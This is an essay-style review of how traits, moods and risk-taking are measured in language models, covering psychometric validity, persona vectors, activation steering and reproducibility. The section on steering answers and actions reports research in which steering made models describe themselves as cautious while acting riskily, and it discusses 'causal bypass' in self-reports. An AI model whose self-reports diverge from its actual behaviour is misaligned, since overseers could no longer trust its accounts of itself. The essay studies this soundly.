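The psychologist Joel Michell has raised a different objection since the 1990s. Whether an attribute is a quantity is an empirical question, and he argues that psychologists have mostly not tested it. Length is a quantity because lengths add up, so two one-metre rods laid end to end match a two-metre rod. There is no obvious way to add levels of extraversion like this. People may differ in extraversion only by order, in which case we can say who is more extraverted but not by how much.

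Whether the spacing between rating options is real, or only their order, matters when researchers average ratings. Suppose model A answers 3 to both of two items, while model B answers 2 and 5. B has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. If the five options are instead scored as 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5, which keeps their order but changes their spacing, A's average becomes 4 and B's stays at 3.5. If only the order is real, neither ranking is more correct than the other.

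A common reply is that equal spacing is a workable approximation, and that a scale which predicts well needs no further defence. Luce and Tukey also worked out ways, in 1964, to test whether a trait is a quantity using order alone. For example, if a test-taker's ability and a question's easiness add up to determine success, the questions must have the same order of difficulty for everyone. Psychologists rarely run such tests, partly because people's answers are noisy. The tests would suit language models better, since a researcher can repeat each question thousands of times.

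Michell's objection doesn't apply to counts. A model that abandons 40 correct answers has abandoned twice as many as one that abandons 20, whatever sycophancy turns out to be.

In *Statistics is not measurement*, Uher (2025) argues that statistics describes relations among data, whatever the data stand for. Software would analyse the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in the same way whether they recorded finger rings or hand gestures. Measurement also requires a traceable connection between the thing studied and the number. Uher argues that rating scales lack one because researchers simply assign numbers to the answers. "Neither agree nor disagree" is scored 3 and "strongly disagree" is scored 1, but someone who chose the first may only have found the item inapplicable, so the higher score may not indicate more of the trait.

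According to Uher, psychologists overlook this because their items are written in everyday language. They read an item about talking and mistake people's judgements of the sentence for measurements of talkativeness. Uher makes the same criticism of language-based models. It applies especially well to them because a model can give consistent answers just by recognising which items have similar meanings.

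Uher accepts that rating scales have predictive power, which is all their users want for many purposes. Uher also cites Borsboom as an example of confusing statistical variables with reality. This criticism seems unfair, because the 2004 definition requires much the same thing as Uher does, a real connection between the attribute and the score. Such a connection is very hard to demonstrate in people, because nobody can directly increase a person's extraversion.

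### Finding a trait direction

Researchers can try to find a measured trait inside a language model by examining its activations, the list of thousands of numbers that represents each token as the model processes text. Each layer computes new values from this list and adds them to it, and the final list determines the probability of each possible next token. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in the space of activations. The more strongly the text expresses the concept, the further the activations lie in that direction.

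In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used this idea to find what they called persona vectors, for traits such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method, which starts from nothing more than a description of the trait:

1. Prompt the model to show the trait, and record its activations as it answers.
2. Do the same with prompts for the opposite behaviour.
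3. Average each set of activations and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the trait direction.
4. To steer the model, add a multiple of this direction to its activations while it writes. A negative multiple suppresses the trait.

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, which average (3, 1) for extraverted characters and (1, 2) for introverted ones. The direction is the difference between these averages, (2, −1). The trait is read from new activations by multiplying each one by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. This gives 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0 for the introverted average and 5 for the extraverted one. Adding half the direction to (1, 2) produces (2, 1.5), which has a reading of 2.5. The later layers then compute the next token as if the character were halfway between introverted and extraverted.

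In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) looked for directions in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B that match Big Five scores. The model answered the 50 IPIP items as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, and explained its answers. The researchers used these explanations as character descriptions in new prompts and had the model answer ten unrelated questions in character. They then used regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait score.

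To test the extraversion direction, the researchers asked the model to choose the five statements that best described it from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. Steering moved its choices from one group to the other. But when the prompt also described an extraverted character, the same steering had no observable effect. Answers to open-ended questions hardly changed either, although the researchers judged these only by reading them. The directions may also represent something specific to the questionnaire, since the character descriptions were the model's own explanations of its questionnaire answers.

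A model can also represent a trait without having it. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) asked models which Big Five trait each of 60 questionnaire items belongs to. A simple classifier could identify the right trait from the activations about a fifth of the way through the network. The researchers then changed the neurons that responded most selectively to a trait. In the best cases, this changed the classifier's output to the intended trait about 80 per cent of the time, but changed the model's answer to that trait only about 50 per cent of the time. Such neurons help a model sort sentences about extraversion, but this is no evidence that the model is extraverted.

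Researchers also disagree about how well the traits separate. Frising and Balcells found that the trait directions were nearly independent, whereas *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Bhandari and colleagues in which the Big Five directions depended on each other. If the directions overlap, steering one trait will change others too. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues more generally that anyone trying to increase a model's honesty needs to specify what else the intervention may change.

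### Steering answers and actions

For a questionnaire to measure a trait that matters, the internal state behind the answers should also affect behaviour. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. Four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters played two risk-taking games, one with cards and one with a balloon that can burst. They also completed the 44-item Big Five Inventory, which the researchers scored for a risk-taking profile, and DOSPERT, a questionnaire about risky activities.

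The researchers found directions in four ways and added them at matched strengths during the games and the questionnaires. The table shows the median effects, measured in standard deviations of the effects that random directions produced. They counted an effect only if it exceeded 3.5 standard deviations.

| Source of the direction | Games | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
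| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions from descriptions of people (the last two rows) had a clear effect in 31 of 40 tests with questionnaires and in none of the 40 tests with games. Steering up to eight times as strongly did not change this pattern.

Directions from game instructions affected both, but largely because of surface cues. One instruction was to flip as many cards as possible, so the direction may partly represent "choose a large number". After the researchers removed twelve such cues, only 32 per cent of the effect on the games remained. Directions from the model's own choices kept 74 per cent of theirs, but they don't represent a general taste for risk either, since their effect fell to 7 per cent when the researchers applied them to the other game.

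Under the causal definition, this result counts against the questionnaires as measures of risk-taking. Something inside these models can make the scores vary, but it barely affects how much risk they take. It looks more like a tendency to describe oneself as a risk-taker. By combining two directions, the researchers could make a model report more caution while taking more risks, or the reverse, in 69 to 89 per cent of attempts, depending on the model.

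The models are small by current standards, though, and self-description and behaviour might share a cause that no single direction captures. Kocielnik and colleagues also cite a contrary finding that fine-tuning models on risky choices can lead them to describe themselves as risk-seeking. Training may therefore connect self-description and behaviour in a way that steering does not detect.

### Ratings and internal states

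Steering can put a model into a state it would never reach in normal use. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, also examined states that arose during conversations. They ran 100 conversations with each of eight models, which ranged from 1 to 27 billion parameters. After every reply, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They compared each rating with a probe, which measures the model's activations along the direction for that state. These states are passing moods rather than stable traits, but measuring them raises the same problem.

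Steering the models by pushing their activations along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. This is some evidence that the ratings measure the states, but it is not enough to conclude that they do.

In the unsteered conversations, however, the ratings barely followed the state before the question. Only 13 of the 32 combinations had a clear positive relation, and in those the earlier state explained 2.0 per cent of the variance in ratings on average. Readings at the start of the answer explained more, 13.6 per cent in the 19 combinations with a clear relation. But by then the question had moved the reading by about three standard deviations, and a neutral question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far.

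The ratings also lacked discriminant validity. A rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations, where chance would give about 8. Larger models were no better.

The probes could be at fault, since they may pick up the mood a reply expresses rather than a state behind it. But they weren't meaningless, because when the researchers steered replies along them, another model could tell which of two replies was, for example, happier, with a median accuracy of 82 per cent. A self-rating that doesn't even follow the mood of the model's last reply is hard to defend as a measure of the model's mood.

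A state can also affect behaviour without affecting self-report. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a "pain" state into models' activations. The state changed the models' behaviour and remained readable where the answer forms, and the models could learn to name it without error. Without that training, they reported it no more often than matched controls did, except in one case where the excess was 2.2 percentage points. By the causal definition, these reports don't measure the state even if it exists.

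### The missing experiment

A direction that changes a model's questionnaire score is a possible cause of the score, but it may not be the reason scores differ between models. Similarly, adding salt to a soup makes it taste stronger, but one restaurant's soup may taste stronger than another's for a different reason. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden warn against the reverse mistake of treating a latent variable that accounts for differences between people as a process within each person.

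To show that a questionnaire measures risk-taking in models, researchers would need models that already differ in it. They could train copies of one open model on more or less risky choices, using examples that never mention personality. Because the copies start from the same network, a direction should mean roughly the same thing in each, which isn't true of unrelated models. The experiment could then run as follows:

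1. Find a direction that distinguishes risky from cautious choices across several tasks, and check that it also affects choices in a task that played no part in finding it.
2. Read each copy's level along this direction in ordinary conversations, before it sees a questionnaire.
3. Give every copy the questionnaire and the behavioural tasks, and check whether copies with higher levels have higher scores and take more risks.
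4. Repeat both with the level set to the same value in every copy.
5. Repeat both again with random directions and with directions for unrelated traits.

Suppose the variance of the questionnaire scores across copies is 0.10. If it falls to 0.03 when the researchers set the internal state to the same level in every copy, but only to 0.09 when they do the same along a random direction, most of the differences in scores depended on that state. If it falls only to 0.09 in both cases, the scores differ for some other reason, even if steering can change them. The differences in risk-taking should shrink too. If they don't, the researchers have found only a cause of how the copies describe themselves.

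The fourth step is meant to detect what Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call causal bypass in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. In causal bypass, a self-report relies on signals that correlate with what it describes but have no causal connection to it. For example, a copy trained on risky choices might also pick up the vocabulary of gamblers and call itself bold only because of that vocabulary. Tang and colleagues found that ordinary training in self-report leads to causal bypass. Reports were more accurate when the researchers changed internal values and trained the models to report the changed values. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies a similar standard and counts a report as introspective only if changing the internal state would change the report.

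The studies of risk-taking and of mood each did part of this experiment. Kocielnik and colleagues applied the same steering to questionnaires and behaviour, but didn't explain why unsteered scores differ. Martorell and Bianchi studied natural variation, but only within conversations, and didn't test whether it disappears when the state is constant. Outside researchers could run the full experiment on open models today. For the most widely used chatbots, they would need the developers' help, because the public can't access the activations.

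## What a science of language models would require

Suppose researchers train copies of one open model on risky choices and show that a questionnaire measures risk-taking in those copies. Their result is a fact about a few closely related networks. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) argues that a finding about what a particular model can or can't do becomes scientific knowledge only when it comes with an explanation of why and under what conditions it holds, so that it applies to cases nobody has tested.

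A science of language models would require measurement, because without comparable scores nobody could tell whether a training method had changed anything. Measurement can also improve theory. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of early thermometers. Disagreements between their readings led to more reliable instruments, and calibrating them led to a better understanding of temperature. But measuring temperature doesn't explain why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Similarly, a good test could establish that one chatbot defers to users more than another without showing how training produced the difference.

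### Competing proposals

Before chatbots were in wide use, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, proposed studying machines as biologists study animals. They borrow four questions from Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared a Nobel Prize for founding the study of animal behaviour. Applied to a chatbot that flatters users, the questions would be:

- **Mechanism.** Which processes in the model produce a flattering reply?
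- **Development.** How did the model acquire the habit, for example from human ratings during training?
- **Function.** Why does the habit persist? Perhaps users prefer flattering chatbots, so companies keep them.
- **Evolution.** What did the model inherit from earlier systems, such as their training data or design?

A full explanation answers all four questions. Rahwan and colleagues note that researchers have paid less attention to function and evolution. Explanations of these two kinds are also hard to test, because people can usually think of a commercial reason for a habit after the fact. Rahwan and colleagues also want to study groups of machines, and machines together with people, which a test given to one model can't cover.

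In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) take experimental psychology as their example. They distrust self-report and prefer tasks in which a model with a certain ability would behave differently from one without it, with controls to rule out other reasons for the behaviour. On this view, an explanation can refer to an ability or strategy even if nobody has found it inside the network, just as we explain what people do without examining their neurons.

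*From Prompts to Constructs* describes an experiment by Strachan and colleagues in which controls showed that a test had ranked two models the wrong way round. In a faux pas test, a character says something hurtful, and the test-taker must work out that the speaker didn't know it would hurt. Llama 2 70B did better than people, while GPT-4 did poorly. The researchers then wrote stories in which the speaker did know. Llama 2's answers didn't change accordingly, so its high score had come from a bias toward answering that the speaker didn't know. GPT-4 had declined to say whether the speaker knew, but answered correctly when asked which was more likely.

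In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) compare language models to systems such as the ocean, whose waves are hard to predict from the properties of a water molecule. They count a rule as an explanation if it predicts some aspect of a model's output, and prefer rules that are short and predict a lot. Suppose a model gets stuck repeating itself on 20 per cent of prompts. Before we know anything about a prompt, our uncertainty about whether the model will repeat itself is 0.72 bits. If a rule picks out half of the prompts, and repetition occurs in 40 per cent of those and in none of the others, the average uncertainty falls to 0.49 bits. The rule's length matters because a complete copy of the model would predict all of its output without explaining any of it.

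Researchers who study internal mechanisms look for the components that produce a behaviour, and they check by changing those components, as in the activation studies. Holtzman and colleagues think this work goes better when someone has described the behaviour first. In their example, researchers knew that Transformers (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) can copy names from earlier in a text, so they looked for the parts responsible. They found that some attention heads, components that draw on earlier tokens, did the copying. They then found related heads that continue more abstract patterns and seem to help models learn from examples in a prompt.

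Weidinger and colleagues draw lessons from car safety, aviation and medicine. They want theories with testable hypotheses too, but they judge an evaluation mainly by whether it predicts how a system performs in use. After COVID-19 vaccination began, reports to an American database of side effects revealed cases of heart inflammation, which led to a warning and an adjusted dosage for males aged 12 to 17. Similarly, AI researchers might discover that users often misunderstand code that passes every test, and then add a readability test. This kind of science can prevent a lot of harm before anyone understands the cause. But someone has to notice a failure first, whereas knowledge of a mechanism might allow researchers to predict a failure that has not happened yet.

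These proposals are mostly compatible, since they address different questions about the same behaviour. They also share several requirements, and researchers are much closer to meeting some than others.

### Stable objects of study

In principle, language models are easier to study than people. Holtzman and colleagues point out that a researcher can save a model's exact state, repeat an experiment precisely, and alter a copy without harming the original. But they add that these advantages largely disappear when a company controls access to the model, because the company can change or withdraw it at any time.

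*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports measurements made between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten of the fifteen models originally named were no longer available. The researchers could still reanalyse the saved outputs, but they could no longer test their suspicion that some models had failed because they spent too long reasoning before answering. In a simplified check on 11 newer models, eight failed with a tight limit on output and succeeded with a generous one, which makes the explanation plausible but does not confirm it for the original models.

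The withdrawal of models affects a large body of research. According to a review cited in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), more than 4,600 peer-reviewed studies evaluated language models in clinical medicine between January 2022 and September 2025, and about 66 per cent of the models evaluated were OpenAI's.

Replications of studies that use language models fail mainly for reasons other than the withdrawal of a model. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) started from 69 software engineering articles that had used OpenAI's services and partially reproduced only two. Most of the obstacles were familiar, such as missing files, poor documentation and faulty code. Withdrawn models were the only obstacle specific to language models.

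A replication can also test whether a finding still holds once the model studied is no longer available. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) revisits a study of three GPT versions that OpenAI planned to shut down in 2026. In the original study, the models found most of the security flaws in blockchain programs but also raised many false alarms. The replication first repeats the study with the same prompt, data and scoring, and then moves to other families of models. If only the second step gave a different result, the difference would probably be due to the models. Without the first step, it could equally be due to an error in the original study.

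### Risky predictions

Meehl wanted theories to face "grave danger" of refutation, a standard that Sühr and colleagues apply to comparisons of average scores. The reason is that a successful prediction supports a theory more strongly when the predicted result would be unlikely if the theory were false. Suppose we give a theory a 20 per cent chance of being true, and it implies a certain result. If the result would have a 50 per cent chance of occurring were the theory false, observing it raises the theory's chance of being true to 33 per cent, compared with 83 per cent if the result would have only a 5 per cent chance.

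A prediction that two scores will correlate positively is usually a weak test. Sühr and colleagues imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose developers say that it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on it. Model size and the amount of training data would produce the same correlation even if IntelliBench didn't measure intelligence. The argument is also circular, because it assumes that the other benchmarks measure intelligence. If they don't, a strong correlation with them is evidence against the developers' claim.

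Researchers put claims that GPT-4 could reason about other people's beliefs to a harder test by changing the story in one false-belief task so that an object was on a box instead of in it. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5 per cent to zero, a result cited in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*. Anyone who understood the characters' beliefs should have answered both versions correctly. A newer model might well pass, but psychological claims about models ought to be tested this way. Kearns's prediction of scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis could also have failed, but it succeeded.

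### From training to behaviour

Researchers know exactly how a model's parameters change at each step of training, but they can rarely predict from this which behaviour will result. A useful law would connect something that developers control, such as the training data, with behaviour that users see.

There are a few candidate explanations. Hagendorff and colleagues describe work by Chan and colleagues that traces models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt to training data in which items tend to appear in clusters and many items are rare. This is a good kind of explanation because researchers can change the data and see whether the ability disappears. Holtzman and colleagues mention a simpler link between repeated documents in the training data and a model's tendency to reproduce its training text.

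Nothing comparable exists for most of the traits that psychometric studies report. Meyer and colleagues measured response bias with some care, for example, but only in instruction-tuned models, so their study can't show which stage of training produces it.

Sühr and colleagues think the ability to intervene on models gives researchers a major advantage over psychologists. For example, researchers can give every model the same extra training on a task before testing it. If the differences in scores then shrink, the models that scored higher before had probably just had more preparation. Psychologists cannot realistically give everyone the same education before an intelligence test.

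### The next generation of models

Some findings about language models no longer hold. Early studies found that GPT-3 made many of the same errors of judgement as people. Hagendorff and colleagues report that these biases largely disappeared in later models, either because the models reasoned better or because their training data included the test questions. Anyone who had concluded from the early studies that language models in general have these biases would have been wrong within a few years.

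Claims about what models can't do also become outdated quickly. In April 2025, Argyle and colleagues gave complex reasoning as an example of something that might be beyond any language model. GPT-6 Astra has since shown otherwise with a near-perfect score on FrontierMath. As Argyle and colleagues themselves explain, such claims are risky because one success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure has at least four possible causes: the task may be too hard for all models, it may be too hard only for this one, safety training may interfere, or the prompt may be poor.

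Descriptions of behaviour may stay useful for longer than descriptions of mechanisms. Before Transformers, most language models were recurrent networks, which process a text one step at a time. Holtzman and colleagues note that the methods for examining the internal states of recurrent networks became useless when the field switched to Transformers. Both types of network copy from earlier text, though, so a test for copying still works. Holtzman and colleagues also imagine a future "Newformer" without the attention heads that Transformers use. Today's work on attention heads would not apply to it, but researchers could test it for copying on the day of its release.

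### Standards and a workflow

Argyle and colleagues propose that every study report at least the model, the date, how the researchers accessed it, all the settings and the full prompts. Eight of the software engineering studies didn't report even the model, referring only to "ChatGPT" or "LLM".

Sühr and colleagues point to shared software for running benchmarks, such as Stanford's HELM, but know of no widely adopted standard for developing and validating benchmarks. They suggest starting from the American standards for psychological testing. Good practice will also require money and computing time. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours on specialised chips for the open ones. They conclude that the field needs institutions comparable to the agencies that test cars and medicines.

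The psychologist Zhicheng Lin published the most detailed procedure for a single study in a 2025 preprint. It has six stages. Researchers first decide what kind of claim the study will make, which determines what evidence they need. They then build and validate the test, design the experiment, run it and keep full records, analyse the data, and report conclusions no broader than the evidence.

| Claim | Main evidence required |
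|---|---|
| The model performs a research task, such as sorting texts | Agreement with human coders or known answers |
| The model shows a stable pattern of behaviour | Reliability, the expected structure, and the expected relations to other measures |
| The model answers as a particular group of people would | Also a close match with data from that group, and measurement invariance before any comparison of averages |
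| The model works as the human mind does | Also experiments on its internal mechanisms |

Lin also recommends modest names for tests, so a test of how well a model structures its answers should be called a test of "response-organization tendency", not conscientiousness, unless someone has shown that the two are equivalent. Researchers can decide how often to repeat a test by first setting the precision they need. For example, if a model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs, researchers need about 25 runs to estimate its average to within 0.2 points with 95 per cent confidence.

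The workflow would have prevented many of the mistakes in this field, especially counting repeated runs as independent test-takers. But one of its recommendations conflicts with Meehl's demand that tests put a theory at risk. When the items don't form the expected factors, Lin recommends redesigning the test before giving up the construct. Redesigning once or twice is reasonable, since the items may be at fault. But if researchers can keep redesigning indefinitely, no result will count against the construct. They could avoid this by stating in advance how many redesigns they will try.

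### Four open problems

Even a careful study can't settle some of the questions that a measurement science depends on. Sühr and colleagues list four:

1. **The test-taker.** Different studies may treat a model as an individual or as a population, but each should justify its choice.
2. **The sample.** A representative sample is hard to define, partly because models may fall into distinct classes, such as general chatbots and programs specialised in code, which would need separate analyses.
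3. **Rapid progress.** The population may change before researchers can define it, and leaked questions can distort the scores of any popular test.
4. **The constructs.** Researchers need to find the dimensions on which models differ, and these may not match any human trait.

Researchers can partly solve the second and third problems by creating a population of models instead of sampling from an existing one. They can train many models with the same method and vary only the data, the size or the random starting values. They then know exactly what the population is, and it doesn't change when a company releases a new product. Training many models is expensive, so these populations are limited to models far smaller than the ones people use.

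### Are general findings possible?

A sceptic can argue that none of this will help, because models change too fast and depend too much on context for general findings. There is good evidence for both objections. *From Prompts to Constructs* notes that evidence of reliability for one version of a model does not carry over to the next. It also cites studies where trivial formatting changes altered accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, and one where relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences.

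Sensitivity to context doesn't rule out general findings, however, if the effects of context follow a pattern. In another experiment described there, Gui and Toubia asked a model whether customers would buy a product at different prices. Implausibly, raising the price at first made a purchase more likely. The researchers' explanation was that the model took a higher price as a sign that other things, such as competitors' prices, had changed too. Demand became more plausible when they told the model explicitly about the experiment, so the seemingly arbitrary response to wording had an identifiable cause.

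The best answer to the complaint about rapid change is that some regularities have lasted through several generations of models. The best known are scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) falls as the model, its training data and the computing power grow. A simple version for size is

loss = *A* / *N*^*α*

where *N* is the number of parameters, and *A* and *α* are constants estimated from smaller models. If *α* is 0.08, every tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by about 17 per cent. Developers can use such a curve to predict the loss of a large model before they train it. This is a risky prediction in Meehl's sense, because it gives a specific number that could easily be wrong.

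But loss is an average over enormous amounts of text, and models with similarly low loss can behave very differently. We can't predict from loss alone whether a chatbot will flatter its users, which also depends on later training. Hagendorff and colleagues mention research on tasks at which larger models do worse, so even performance doesn't always improve with size.

Regularities also exist inside models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) tracks attention heads that focus on the previous token through the training of the Pythia models, a family of open models trained repeatedly from different random starting values. The heads developed in much the same way each time, though their positions in the network were less consistent. In larger models, they appeared earlier, developed faster and reached higher peaks. The result is encouraging,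 but the largest of these models had only 410 million parameters and all belonged to one family, so it doesn't show that the pattern holds for models from different companies.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, give the sceptic better support. They trained two families of open models, OLMo2 and OPT, on particular tasks and tested them on several kinds of unfamiliar data. They wanted to know whether doing well on one unfamiliar test went with doing well on another, beyond what performance on familiar data already explained. Suppose two unfamiliar tests correlate at 0.6 with each other and at 0.7 with performance on familiar data. The correlation that remains after controlling for familiar data is

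(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.22

In the actual experiments, the remaining correlations followed no general pattern. Whether two tests were positively or negatively related depended strongly on the model.

These results are compatible with scaling laws. Much of what models have in common may come from their size and general performance, which the laws describe well, while the differences between equally capable models may be much less regular. Kearns's analysis of benchmarks is consistent with this, since the dominant factor disappeared after accounting for size. Such irregularity would be a problem for personality research and for auditors, because both are mainly interested in differences that capability doesn't explain.

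Researchers could test how far the sceptic is right by publishing predictions about models that don't exist yet. For example, Meyer and colleagues could predict that the correlation between forward and reverse means for neuroticism, which was 0.68 in the models they tested, will be between 0.5 and 0.8 in the next fifty models released. Anyone could check the prediction, since it would only require running a questionnaire on those models.
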